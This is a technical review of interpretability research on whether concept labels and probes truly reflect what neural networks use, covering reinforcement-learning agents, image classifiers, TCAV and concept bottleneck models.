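Researchers who can measure many physical variables must still decide which ones belong in an explanation. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, call a concept decision-relevant if removing it would leave the policy unable to distinguish states that need different actions. Without the direction of the pole's lean, for example, a policy would treat left-leaning and right-leaning poles alike, even though they need opposite pushes.

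To make this precise, they use *Q(s, a)*, the total future reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards discounted by a factor *γ* per step. The distance between two states is the largest difference in *Q* for any one action:

*D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|*

The *abstraction error* *ε* of a set of concepts is the largest distance between any two states that have the same value for every concept. Raman and colleagues show that a policy restricted to those concepts loses at most *2ε/(1 − γ)²* in expected reward compared with the best possible policy. This bound is loose. With *γ* = 0.99 the multiplier is 20,000, but a cart-pole policy that earns one point per step can earn at most 100 in discounted reward, so the bound is informative only if *ε* is below 0.005.

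The selection algorithm uses a sample of play to choose a limited number of concepts. It tries to minimise the total distance between states that the concepts fail to separate, and to separate at least 75 per cent of the pairs of states in which the policy acts differently. For cart-pole, the researchers turned the four state variables into 12 yes-or-no concepts, with two thresholds each for position and angle and four for each velocity, and allowed the algorithm to choose three. They compared it with choosing at random, choosing the concepts that vary most, and a greedy method that picks concepts associated with differences in *Q*. They ran every experiment with six random seeds.

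When the concept values were exact, the algorithm's cart-pole policy earned 159 per cent more reward than the best alternative. The advantage was 44 per cent in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28 per cent in a grid-world puzzle and 5 per cent in the video game Boxing, but the algorithm did poorly in Pong. When networks predicted the concepts from images, the algorithm still led by at least 58 per cent in cart-pole. However, choosing good concepts did not make up for predicting them inaccurately. On a scale from 0 to 100, cart-pole policies never scored above 43 when the predictors were 85 per cent accurate, but could score 77 with three concepts predicted at 95 per cent accuracy.

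Raman and colleagues also corrected a random half of the predicted concepts while the policies were running. In cart-pole, the algorithm's policy then had a reward 40 per cent higher than the alternatives, but only 7 per cent higher than its own reward without corrections. Correcting three quarters of the concepts raised its reward by 30 per cent, so the policy did use the concept values it received.

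The location of prediction errors matters as much as their number. A version of the algorithm for imperfect predictors assumes that errors are random and independent. If two states differ on a concept that the network predicts with accuracy *δ*, they still look different with probability *δ² + (1 − δ)²*. That is 0.905 for an accuracy of 95 per cent and 0.745 for 85 per cent, roughly the accuracy of the velocity concepts in cart-pole. But there is also a proof that no choice of concepts is safe against errors in the worst places. Even nearly perfect predictors can make the two most different states look identical. The hazard readout that fails only at close range is an example of this problem.

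A predictor that confuses the angle with the push breaks the assumption of random errors, because its mistakes cluster in states where the pole leans one way and is swinging back. It could also distort the selection of concepts. Raman and colleagues chose among concepts whose true values they could compute from the simulator. If someone ran the same algorithm on a probe's readouts, a readout labelled "leaning right" that actually followed the push would separate almost every pair of states with different actions. The algorithm would rank that readout as highly relevant because of this error.

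## Plans and strategies in game-playing agents

Labels in board games and puzzles can be as exact as those from a simulator. A short program can decide, without human annotators, whether a chess player still has both bishops or whether a square holds a box. Because accurate labels are so easy to obtain, the main question is whether the agent uses the information a probe finds. Labels such as "plan" and "strategy" are harder to assign because they describe the agent rather than the board.

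### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, and a search procedure uses both to choose a move. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed this network for human chess concepts. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates a position by combining scores for features such as king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training.

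Some comparison probes used the raw board position as input, and others had to predict random numbers. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity than from the board. Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, a probe placed after ten layers explained more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's total score. A second training run gave similar results, which is evidence of reliability.

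The probe's largest errors included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further ahead during exchanges of pieces, so its evaluation score need not reflect a queen that is about to be captured. There is more reason to expect AlphaZero's network to reflect the capture. The probe's output, labelled "Stockfish score", therefore included information that Stockfish's score leaves out. A program computes the same label every time, but for a judgement like "who stands better", the label is still one engine's estimate.

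McGrath and colleagues warned that their probes could not distinguish a human concept from another that varies with it. To separate the two, researchers have to change one while holding the other fixed, which the rules of chess often prevent. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger also exposes the king to check. Researchers could instead change the network's activity directly, but this may produce activity that never occurs in play, and the later layers may then produce meaningless results.

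Later studies also tested whether concepts could be used in play. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) probed an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite edges of the board, and tested whether the agent could use each concept to win. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's chess network without starting from human labels, and checked that another AI agent could learn them. Four top grandmasters then studied the concepts through puzzles, which didn't require naming them. If another agent can learn a concept, the concept carries information that matters for play, but this doesn't show what the concept should be called.

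### Decoding a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that solves 97.3 per cent of levels it has not seen. Its designers gave it no search procedure and no explicit model of how the puzzle works, so if it plans, it learned to. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move.

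Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts on every square. "Agent approach direction" is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't. The researchers assigned these labels after each episode from what the agent had done. The labels are exact, but they record future behaviour, and calling the probe readouts a plan requires a further inference.

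Each probe saw only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate while learning nothing about directions. For this reason, the researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a class and raises few false alarms.

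For box pushes, the second-layer probes had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 on each of the four directions. A baseline probe trained on the contents of the same square scored 0.96 on "never", 0.31 on one direction and zero on the other three. When both kinds of probe used the surrounding 3-by-3 patch, the baseline rose to about 0.4 on each direction, and the network probes reached 0.93 or 0.94. This is good evidence that the readouts track where boxes will go using something the network has computed.

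The evidence that they are selective is weaker. Bush and colleagues compared their concepts with several alternatives, including the direction in which the agent leaves a square, which was moderately harder to decode. They also considered whether the agent stores a list of coming actions, such as "left in one step, up in two". Probes for the action one to ten steps ahead took a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many weights, but they beat probes trained on the raw board by only a small margin, so the researchers rejected this hypothesis.

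Finding which concept is easiest to decode does not hold one concept fixed while another varies. On a straight stretch of path, the agent enters and leaves each square in the same direction, so the labels for entry and exit direction agree. A stricter comparison would use only squares where the path turns.

### How the decoded plan develops

The readouts, drawn as arrows on the board, tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets over successive rounds of computation. Sometimes two routes lead to the same target at first, and one later switches to another target. When the researchers placed a wall across a route, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows changed in only some levels.

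Two experiments went beyond selected examples. In one, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The readouts predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately over those rounds.

The other experiment tested the kind of prediction that Cronbach and Meehl recommended. If the network searches for a route square by square, a longer route should take longer to find. The researchers built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter later. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long and three extra steps when it was 14 squares long.

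The study also included levels with no agent on the board. The probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets, although in some of these levels the routes later disappeared. These routes are reasonable solutions to the puzzle, but they are false as predictions of behaviour because nothing will push the boxes. The probes may therefore be decoding routes that would work rather than what the agent will do. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary play because the agent solves nearly every level. The decoded routes should be called plans only if they also guide the agent's moves.

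### Changing the plan and the moves

To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels that each had a short and a long solution. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. The two solutions differed in the agent's own path in half of the levels, and in the route along which it pushed a box in the other half.

The researchers then edited the network's activity as the agent played. A trained probe has a list of 32 weights for each class, and adding that list to a square's 32 numbers pushes the probe's output towards that class. At every step, they added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had taken that step or made that push. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with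 random weights of similar size.

The table gives the percentage of successes in 200 levels of each type, averaged over five sets of weights.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

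The random edits are an important control because in most conditions they sent the agent or the box the long way about 30 per cent of the time, and so a change of route is not remarkable by itself. Their effect varied greatly between sets of random weights. Edits using the probes' weights succeeded much more often in every condition, although the advantage was only 25 percentage points for box routes in the first layer.

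These results support the claim that the network uses the readouts. They also partly support the labels, because each label predicted a particular change. In the examples shown, the decoded plan changed on squares that the researchers had not edited, and the agent then followed the new plan.

Alternatively, the edit may have only encouraged the agent's next move. When the agent had a choice of paths, the edited square on the long path was the first one it would step onto, so encouraging that one step could have helped. This explanation is less plausible for the box routes, where the agent may first have to walk around the box to push it the right way.

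A further experiment used 200 corridor levels that the agent always failed without extra time. Adding the probe weights for one or two directions near the corridor's entrance let it solve such levels. In the second layer, edits to the agent's planned path were highly successful, while edits to the box's planned route did no better than random weights. In the third layer, the box edits were much more successful than the agent edits. The two concepts therefore affect the network differently, which would be surprising if both probes had found the same general signal.

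### The opponent's paddle in Pong

An agent can also rely on a correctly labelled concept that nobody expected it to use. Delfosse and colleagues used a policy built from named concepts to discover reliance on the opponent's paddle in Pong. The policy takes a list of objects and their positions, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and uses a decision tree to choose an action from those relations. The positions came from the game's memory, so the label "opponent's paddle" was correct by construction and, unlike a learned concept's value, the value of this concept could not carry hidden extra information.

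For one moment of play, the researchers followed the tree's branches to the chosen action. The choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. They then examined the opponent's movements and found that its paddle follows the ball closely.

Ordinary image-based agents also failed once the opponent was invisible, but the usual explanations did not reveal this weakness. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to these agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

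The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of concepts and trained the policy again. The new policy could play with or without a visible opponent. Its average score in the normal game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the policy that relied on the opponent, so there was no reason to prefer either based on scores alone.

### How often a concept is active and how much it matters

Other researchers let concepts emerge from the network and then test their effects. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained agents to play Go on a 7-by-7 board and sorted each network's internal activity into 64 clusters without human labels. A new policy then chose moves based only on the current position's cluster. For 500 positions, Pravetz replaced the correct cluster with each of five others, and the chosen move changed in 69.4 per cent of the 2,500 cases.

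Pravetz presents this as proof that the clusters drive the agent's decisions, but the design guaranteed that they would, because the policy had no other information about the position. The 69.4 per cent mainly measures how often two clusters lead to different moves.

A second experiment measured how much each cluster mattered to winning. Pravetz replaced the policy's move with a random legal one whenever a given cluster was active, and counted the policy's wins over 500 games against GnuGo, a standard Go program. Without replacements, the policy won every game.

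| Cluster | Share of positions (%) | Fall in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0 | 9.4 |
| C16 | 15.4 | 48.2 |
| C29 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| C6 | 4.6 | 7.2 |

C47 was active twice as often as C16, but the policy lost only about a fifth as many wins when random moves replaced its own in C47 positions. For each percentage point of positions affected, the win rate fell by 3.1 points for C16 and 0.28 for C47, an elevenfold difference. One possible reason is that C47 covers positions where many moves are good enough, or where the game is already decided. An explanation that ranked concepts by how often they were active would put C47 first and miss C16, which mattered more to winning. For three clusters, the policy won more often with random moves than with its own.

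The importance figures also depend on the opponent. GnuGo is weak on such a small board, and in another of Pravetz's experiments a policy that made the same choice in every position won 97.2 per cent of its games. Beating GnuGo is therefore poor evidence that a policy has a strategy.

The clusters were not very reliable either. Pravetz clustered the same data again from different random starting points and got an adjusted Rand index of 0.214, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. Pravetz attributes the low score partly to the arbitrary numbering of clusters, but the index depends only on which positions are grouped together. Another measure of agreement was higher, at 0.587 out of 1, so the groupings did share some structure. Still, a name chosen for C16 in one run might not fit any cluster in the next.

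### Why influence on actions does not validate a label

If someone named C16 "blocking" and C47 "expanding" and then swapped the names, every result in Pravetz's experiments would stay the same, so the experiments give no reason to prefer either naming. The 48.2 points show that random moves are harmful in C16 positions, but not what those positions have in common. To test "blocking", a researcher would need to compare pairs of positions that differ only in whether there is a threat to block, and check whether the cluster changes with the threat.

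The test of the Sokoban labels was harder to pass. If Bush and colleagues had confused "up" with "down", their edits would have pushed the plan in the wrong direction and the success rates should have fallen. An intervention can support a label when the label predicts the resulting change.

A successful prediction does not rule out another label that predicts the same change. If a Pong agent's "ball height" readout really measured the height of the opponent's paddle, raising the readout would still make the agent move its own paddle up, as the label predicts, however many times a researcher repeated the test. A researcher could find the mistake by moving the ball while keeping the opponent's paddle still, because the readout would not change.

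## Objects and textures in image classifiers

Researchers depend on human annotators to label whether a photograph contains a dog, because no simulator records this. They also cannot easily remove the dog while leaving the lawn, the leash and the owner exactly as they were, so it is hard to tell whether a "dog" readout is responding to the dog or to one of these.

### From example images to a TCAV score

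*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced concept activation vectors and a method for using them, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV). One of the paper's example questions is whether stripes matter when a network classifies a picture as a zebra.

The researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. For one set of concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. The researcher then trains a linear probe to separate the two sets of pictures using the activity of one layer. The concept vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

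The next step is to find out how the "zebra" output responds to a small step in that direction. Let *f(x)* be the layer's activity for a picture *x*, and let *h* be the function by which the later layers turn this activity into a score for "zebra". The picture's sensitivity to stripes is a directional derivative:

*S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v*

The gradient *∇h* lists how fast the zebra score changes with each number in the layer. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of *v* and adding the products gives the sensitivity, which is the score's rate of change along *v*. In an invented example, a layer has only two numbers and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A zebra picture with gradient (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and another with gradient (1, −1) has a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

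The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. If 80 out of 100 pictures have one, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent effect. The size of each sensitivity doesn't affect the score, so a sensitivity of 0.4 counts the same as one of 0.004.

A picture's sensitivity differs from its readout and can be positive even when the picture has no stripes. TCAV therefore tests whether the network's output depends on a direction, but assumes that the direction is labeled correctly.

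### What the random pictures rule out

A classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of pictures, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues guarded against meaningless vectors by repeating the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They kept a concept only if its average TCAV score differed significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test rejected "dotted" vectors that had high scores for zebras. Other researchers compare a concept's scores with those of vectors trained on random pictures alone.

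These tests make it unlikely that a score is due to which random pictures happened to be chosen. They don't show that the effect is large, because if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is significantly different from 0.5. They also don't test whether the label describes the vector correctly, because the concept pictures stay the same while the random ones change. If most of the striped pictures also show grass, the vector can point partly towards grass in all 500 runs.

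Kim and colleagues themselves found signs of this mixing. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a vector labelled "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the example pictures. They suggested using such rankings to find biases in the examples.

They also ran an experiment in which they knew roughly what the right answer should be. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested each network without captions to find out how much it relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cucumbers, the score for the image concept and the accuracy without captions both rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people who saw heatmaps of important pixels instead of TCAV scores picked the more important concept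 only 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

This is good evidence that TCAV can detect what a network uses when the concept vectors are clean. The researchers made the caption examples unusually clean by shuffling all the pixels outside the captions.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when concepts overlap. The researchers generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes and trained networks to recognise, among other classes, striped triangles. When all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common in the data, only the "stripes" and "triangle" vectors had high TCAV scores across several layers. In another version of the data, where only triangles could be red, the "red" vector also had high scores.

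The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it had probably not started using red. The "red" vector had instead become similar to the "triangle" vector, which made a step towards red partly a step towards triangles. More random pictures would not have helped, because red and triangles occur together in those pictures too.

### A horse probe that never saw a horse

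In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke tested how accurate a probe could be without being shown an example of its concept. They used ResNet50, a common image network trained to recognise the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection. They chose 148 kinds of object, including cars, dogs and buildings, from another collection in which objects are outlined. They trained each probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without, and tested it on 100 of each.

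They first trained an ordinary probe for "horse", then ran it on more pictures without horses until it had mistaken 50 of them for horse pictures. They trained a second probe to separate these 50 false positives, used as its "horse" examples, from other pictures without horses. They then tested both probes on the same new pictures, half of which contained horses.

Averaged over the 148 objects, the ordinary probes were 81 per cent accurate and the false-positive probes 74 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary probes beat chance by 31 percentage points and the false-positive probes by 24. A researcher who saw only the 74 per cent figure might well have accepted the vector as representing "horse".

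The ordinary vector for each object, such as "horse", was also similar to the vector trained without that object. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a lower similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations. The accuracy result clearly shows that a probe can do well without examples of its concept. The similarity is harder to interpret because the false positives came from the ordinary probe. They contain whatever that probe responds to, so some similarity is inevitable. A false positive for "horse" might be a cow, whose legs and fur are more closely tied to being a horse than a fence in the background is. The experiment does not show how much of the 74 per cent comes from features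 of the animal and how much from its surroundings.

### Backgrounds, outlines and altered pictures

Three further tests address that question more directly. In the hard-case test, the researchers replaced each test picture's background with a random one that did not contain the object. A probe that relied on pasture to detect horses should then fail.

A linear probe's output is a sum of known contributions, one from each position in the picture. The localisation test's score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline.

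The robustness test compares a picture with an altered copy that still contains the object. If *Δz* is the resulting change in the layer's activity and *v* has length 1, the score is the average of

*1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖*

The alterations were mirroring, adding noise, removing colour and replacing the background. A score of 1 means the alteration did not change the activity along the concept vector.

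The researchers also compared different kinds of probe. An ordinary probe can weight a feature differently depending on where it appears in the picture, while a translation-invariant probe gives it the same weight everywhere. A location-trained probe learns from the outlines to predict which parts of a picture contain the object. A mixed probe averages the vectors of the ordinary and location-trained probes.

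The table gives averages over five repetitions, in which the ordinary probes were slightly more accurate than the 81 per cent above.

| Probe | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with new backgrounds (%) | Evidence inside outline (%) | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary, translation-invariant | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 | 0.957 |
| Location-trained | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 | 0.990 |
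| Location-trained, translation-invariant | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, translation-invariant | 84.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 0.968 |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary probes were only about 5 percentage points better than guessing. Part of the drop may come from the network rather than the probes, since a horse pasted into a kitchen could produce unusual activity. But the location-trained probes dropped only 4 points on the same kind of pictures, so much of the ordinary probes' drop probably comes from their use of backgrounds.

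Making ordinary probes translation-invariant improved them on every measure in the table without reducing accuracy. One reason may be that it removes some position-specific shortcuts. Ordinary "building" probes often responded to the upper corners of a picture, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Translation-invariant probes responded to those corners much less.

Training on outlines improved the results with new backgrounds but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. It can also make a readout too narrow, the other fault that Messick described. Ordinary "car" probes responded to wheels but also to roads and vegetation. Probes trained on location favoured shiny metal, which is part of a car, but people mean more than that by the word.

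The localisation figures depend on the size of the objects. If an object fills 16 per cent of a picture, evidence spread evenly over the picture would score 16 per cent. Differences between probes are therefore more informative than the individual scores.

Every probe scored above 0.96 for robustness to mirroring, noise and loss of colour, but a randomly chosen vector would score more than 0.99 on average, because almost any two directions in a layer with 100,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A high score is therefore evidence for a probe's label only if the probe can also detect the object, though a low score is still evidence against the label.

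### Dog vectors and dog breeds

Despite these results, the vectors are not arbitrary. ResNet50's 1,000 classes include 117 dog breeds but no general class for dogs. If the "dog" vector represents dogs, a small step along it should raise the predictions for the breeds more than for other classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated this sensitivity for all 1,000 classes on pictures of dogs, whereas Kim and colleagues would have used pictures of each class.

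A step along the "dog" vector raised the predictions for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with close to 50 per cent for most other classes. The pattern appeared with every type of probe tested, so it does not depend on one way of calculating the vector.

This result is useful convergent and discriminant evidence because the label predicts which of 1,000 outputs should respond. It would be hard to explain if the vector represented only grass, which appears with many other animals. The separation is imperfect, since scores for some related classes, such as primates, also rose, although less so with translation-invariant probes. A vector that mixed dogs with leads and lawns could probably pass this test too, because leads and lawns appear with most breeds.

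### Layers, random samples and retraining

The result for dogs also depended on the layer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers in which the dog breeds did not stand out, and they doubt that poor decodability was the reason.

Nicolson and colleagues studied such disagreements systematically. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, probes for "striped" were more than 96 per cent accurate in every layer they tested. The TCAV scores in a late layer suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, but the scores in earlier layers did not. In a network trained on the artificial shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative one in another.

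To measure how common this is, they compared each layer's score with the average for random vectors. Their consistency score is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of that average and 0 if they split evenly. Across the combinations of 16 concepts and 6 ImageNet classes, the mean was 0.868. Only 2.1 per cent of the combinations split evenly, but 14 per cent scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side of the average from the rest.

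These contradictions may reflect real differences between layers rather than measurement error. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that layers represent different aspects of a concept, and they show mathematically that vectors in two layers can have the same effect only under conditions that a network is unlikely to meet. If layers do represent different aspects, "striped" is too broad a label for any single layer's vector. The disagreement between layers also means that someone who tests ten layers and reports only one can often choose which conclusion to present.

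The choice of random pictures is a separate source of variation. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random pictures. Their experiments with images, text and tabular data matched this result.

The TCAV score often does not settle as *N* grows, even though the vector does. If a picture's true sensitivity is zero, its estimated sensitivity will be slightly positive in some runs, where it counts as 1, and slightly negative in others, where it counts as 0. A more precise vector makes the estimate smaller, but it is still equally likely to be positive or negative. These errors do not average out over many pictures, because the same vector determines all the signs in a run. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the variance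 of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as *N* grew.

They recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance is then inversely proportional to the number of runs. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue instead for training one precise vector on all the pictures and changing the score. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so a sensitivity near zero counts as about a half. With a suitable curve, and under their statistical assumptions, the new score has the same average as the repeated runs and no greater variance. Both remedies address only random error, so neither would remove grass from a "stripes" vector.

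Retraining the network is a stricter test than retraining the probe. The clearest example uses heart recordings, not photographs. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, trained the same network five times from different random starting points to detect an irregular heart rhythm. They calculated TCAV scores for three clinical concepts at three depths in the network, using vectors trained only on recordings without the irregular rhythm. Of the nine results, three had the same direction in all five networks. Four were significant in the original network but significantly reversed in at least one other, and two were inconclusive.

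Five small networks cannot show how common such reversals are. The reversals are not necessarily errors, because two networks can learn to use the same concept differently. An explanation of one hospital's network need not apply to a retrained copy, but a general claim that "networks of this kind use irregular timing" must hold for retrained copies too. That claim held at the earliest depth tested but not at the middle depth.

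### Concepts discovered without labels

Some methods work without labelled examples by searching the network's activity for concept vectors and scoring how important each one is to each class. People can then name a vector by looking at the pictures, or parts of pictures, that match it best. Working without labelled examples avoids the problem of choosing them badly, but the vectors and their scores may still fail to account for the network's decisions.

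*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026) tested seven of these methods. Kumar and Ahuja first checked the existing measures of *faithfulness*, meaning how well an explanation reflects the network's own computation. In the final layer, the network's weights provide a perfect explanation, with one vector and one importance per class. They randomised the importances, then the vectors as well. A good measure should give worse scores at each step.

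One existing measure gave a perfect score even when the importances were random, because it never used them. Another trained a small network to rebuild the original activity from the concepts. One of its criteria was how often the explanation led to the same top class as the original network. On that criterion, the perfect explanation scored 9 per cent and the completely random one scored 97.6 per cent. Like an overly powerful probe, the added network can produce a high score that is supposed to come from the concepts.

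Kumar and Ahuja instead predict each class score by multiplying each concept's value by its importance and adding the products. They compare the resulting class probabilities with the network's own, using an error that runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. On photographs of objects, with five concepts per class, a sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.195. The other six methods had errors between 0.384 and 0.932, and the researchers judged none of the seven faithful.

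Measuring only agreement on the top class would not have revealed this. A method called ICE chose the same class as the network for 98.9 per cent of pictures, but its probability error was 0.628. Even the true vectors with random importances matched the network's top class 97.5 per cent of the time.

The comparison covers only the final layer and favours explanations that a person could add up in the same simple way. Swapping the concepts' names would not change the results, as with Pravetz's clusters in Go.

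## Bird attributes and medical findings in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model bases its decision only on concepts that its designers named in advance. It therefore avoids a problem with concept vectors computed after training, which may point in directions that the network hardly uses. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed that these models could compete with ordinary neural networks at identifying birds in photographs and grading arthritis in knee X-rays. Much of the later criticism uses the same two tasks.

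### The concept predictor and the decision layer

The model has a concept predictor *g*, which turns a picture *x* into one number per concept, and a decision layer *f*, which turns those numbers into an answer, *f(g(x))*. For the X-rays, the concepts were ten findings that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer was a severity grade from 0 to 3. For the birds, the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black, and the answer was one of 200 species.

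Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- In *independent* training, the predictor learns the concepts from pictures, while the decision layer learns from the true concept labels.
- In *sequential* training, the predictor learns first, and the decision layer then learns from the predictor's outputs.
- In *joint* training, both parts learn together to minimise the error in the final answer plus *λ* times the error in the concepts. With a small *λ*, the predictor can give up some concept accuracy for better final answers.

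The jointly trained model misidentified 19.9 per cent of the birds, the independently trained model 24.0 per cent, the sequentially trained model 24.3 per cent and an ordinary network 17.5 per cent. On the X-rays, all three training schemes produced models about as accurate as an ordinary network. These error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the three schemes.

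The predictors got about 97 per cent of the bird attributes right. But the annotators' labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird its species' majority label for each attribute. If most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. A predictor that recognised crows and output their usual wing colour would therefore score perfectly on this attribute for crows without detecting the colour of any wing.

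*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) examined the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 used this bird dataset. It lists noisy, missing and subjective labels among the dataset's faults.

### How a correct answer can reveal the species

The numbers in a bottleneck are often probabilities, which can carry more information than a yes or no. *Leakage* occurs when a concept's predicted value contains information about the final answer, or about other concepts, that the concept itself does not.

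In a hypothetical example, a "black wings" unit returns 0.93 for every crow and 0.97 for every raven. Both species have black wings, so with a threshold of 0.5 the unit is correct for every bird. The decision layer computes 100 × (readout − 0.95) and converts the result into a probability of "raven" with the standard logistic function. A crow gets −2, or 12 per cent, and a raven gets +2, or 88 per cent. The model can therefore use the "black wings" readout to distinguish the two species, even though both have black wings.

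Joint training rewards this. If the error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, lowering the crows' readout from 0.97 to 0.93 raises the average concept error by only 0.021, while the average species error falls from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to 0.127. The change therefore lowers the total training error unless *λ*, the weight on concept error, is above about 27. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds.

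Now suppose an expert looks at a crow that the model has classified correctly, confirms that its wings are black and sets the readout to 1. This correct value changes the decision layer's score to +5, and the model now misclassifies the crow as a raven with a probability of 99 per cent.

### Bottlenecks with one finding or irrelevant concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training X-ray models with only one finding in the bottleneck, using each of the ten findings in turn. For comparison, they gave a decision layer the radiologists' true value for the same finding. The table shows root mean square errors in the severity grade, averaged over five random starting points.

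| Source of the findings | Error with one finding (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

For every finding, the jointly trained models had lower errors than predictions based on the finding's true value, so their single unit must have carried information beyond the finding it was named after. Models using one predicted finding also did almost as well as models using all ten.

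Margeloiu and colleagues considered the other two schemes similar to the true values, and suggested that only independent training might provide the intended benefits of concept bottleneck models. Their figures for sequential training are less reassuring, because its error was lower than that of the true values for nine of the ten findings and equal for the tenth.

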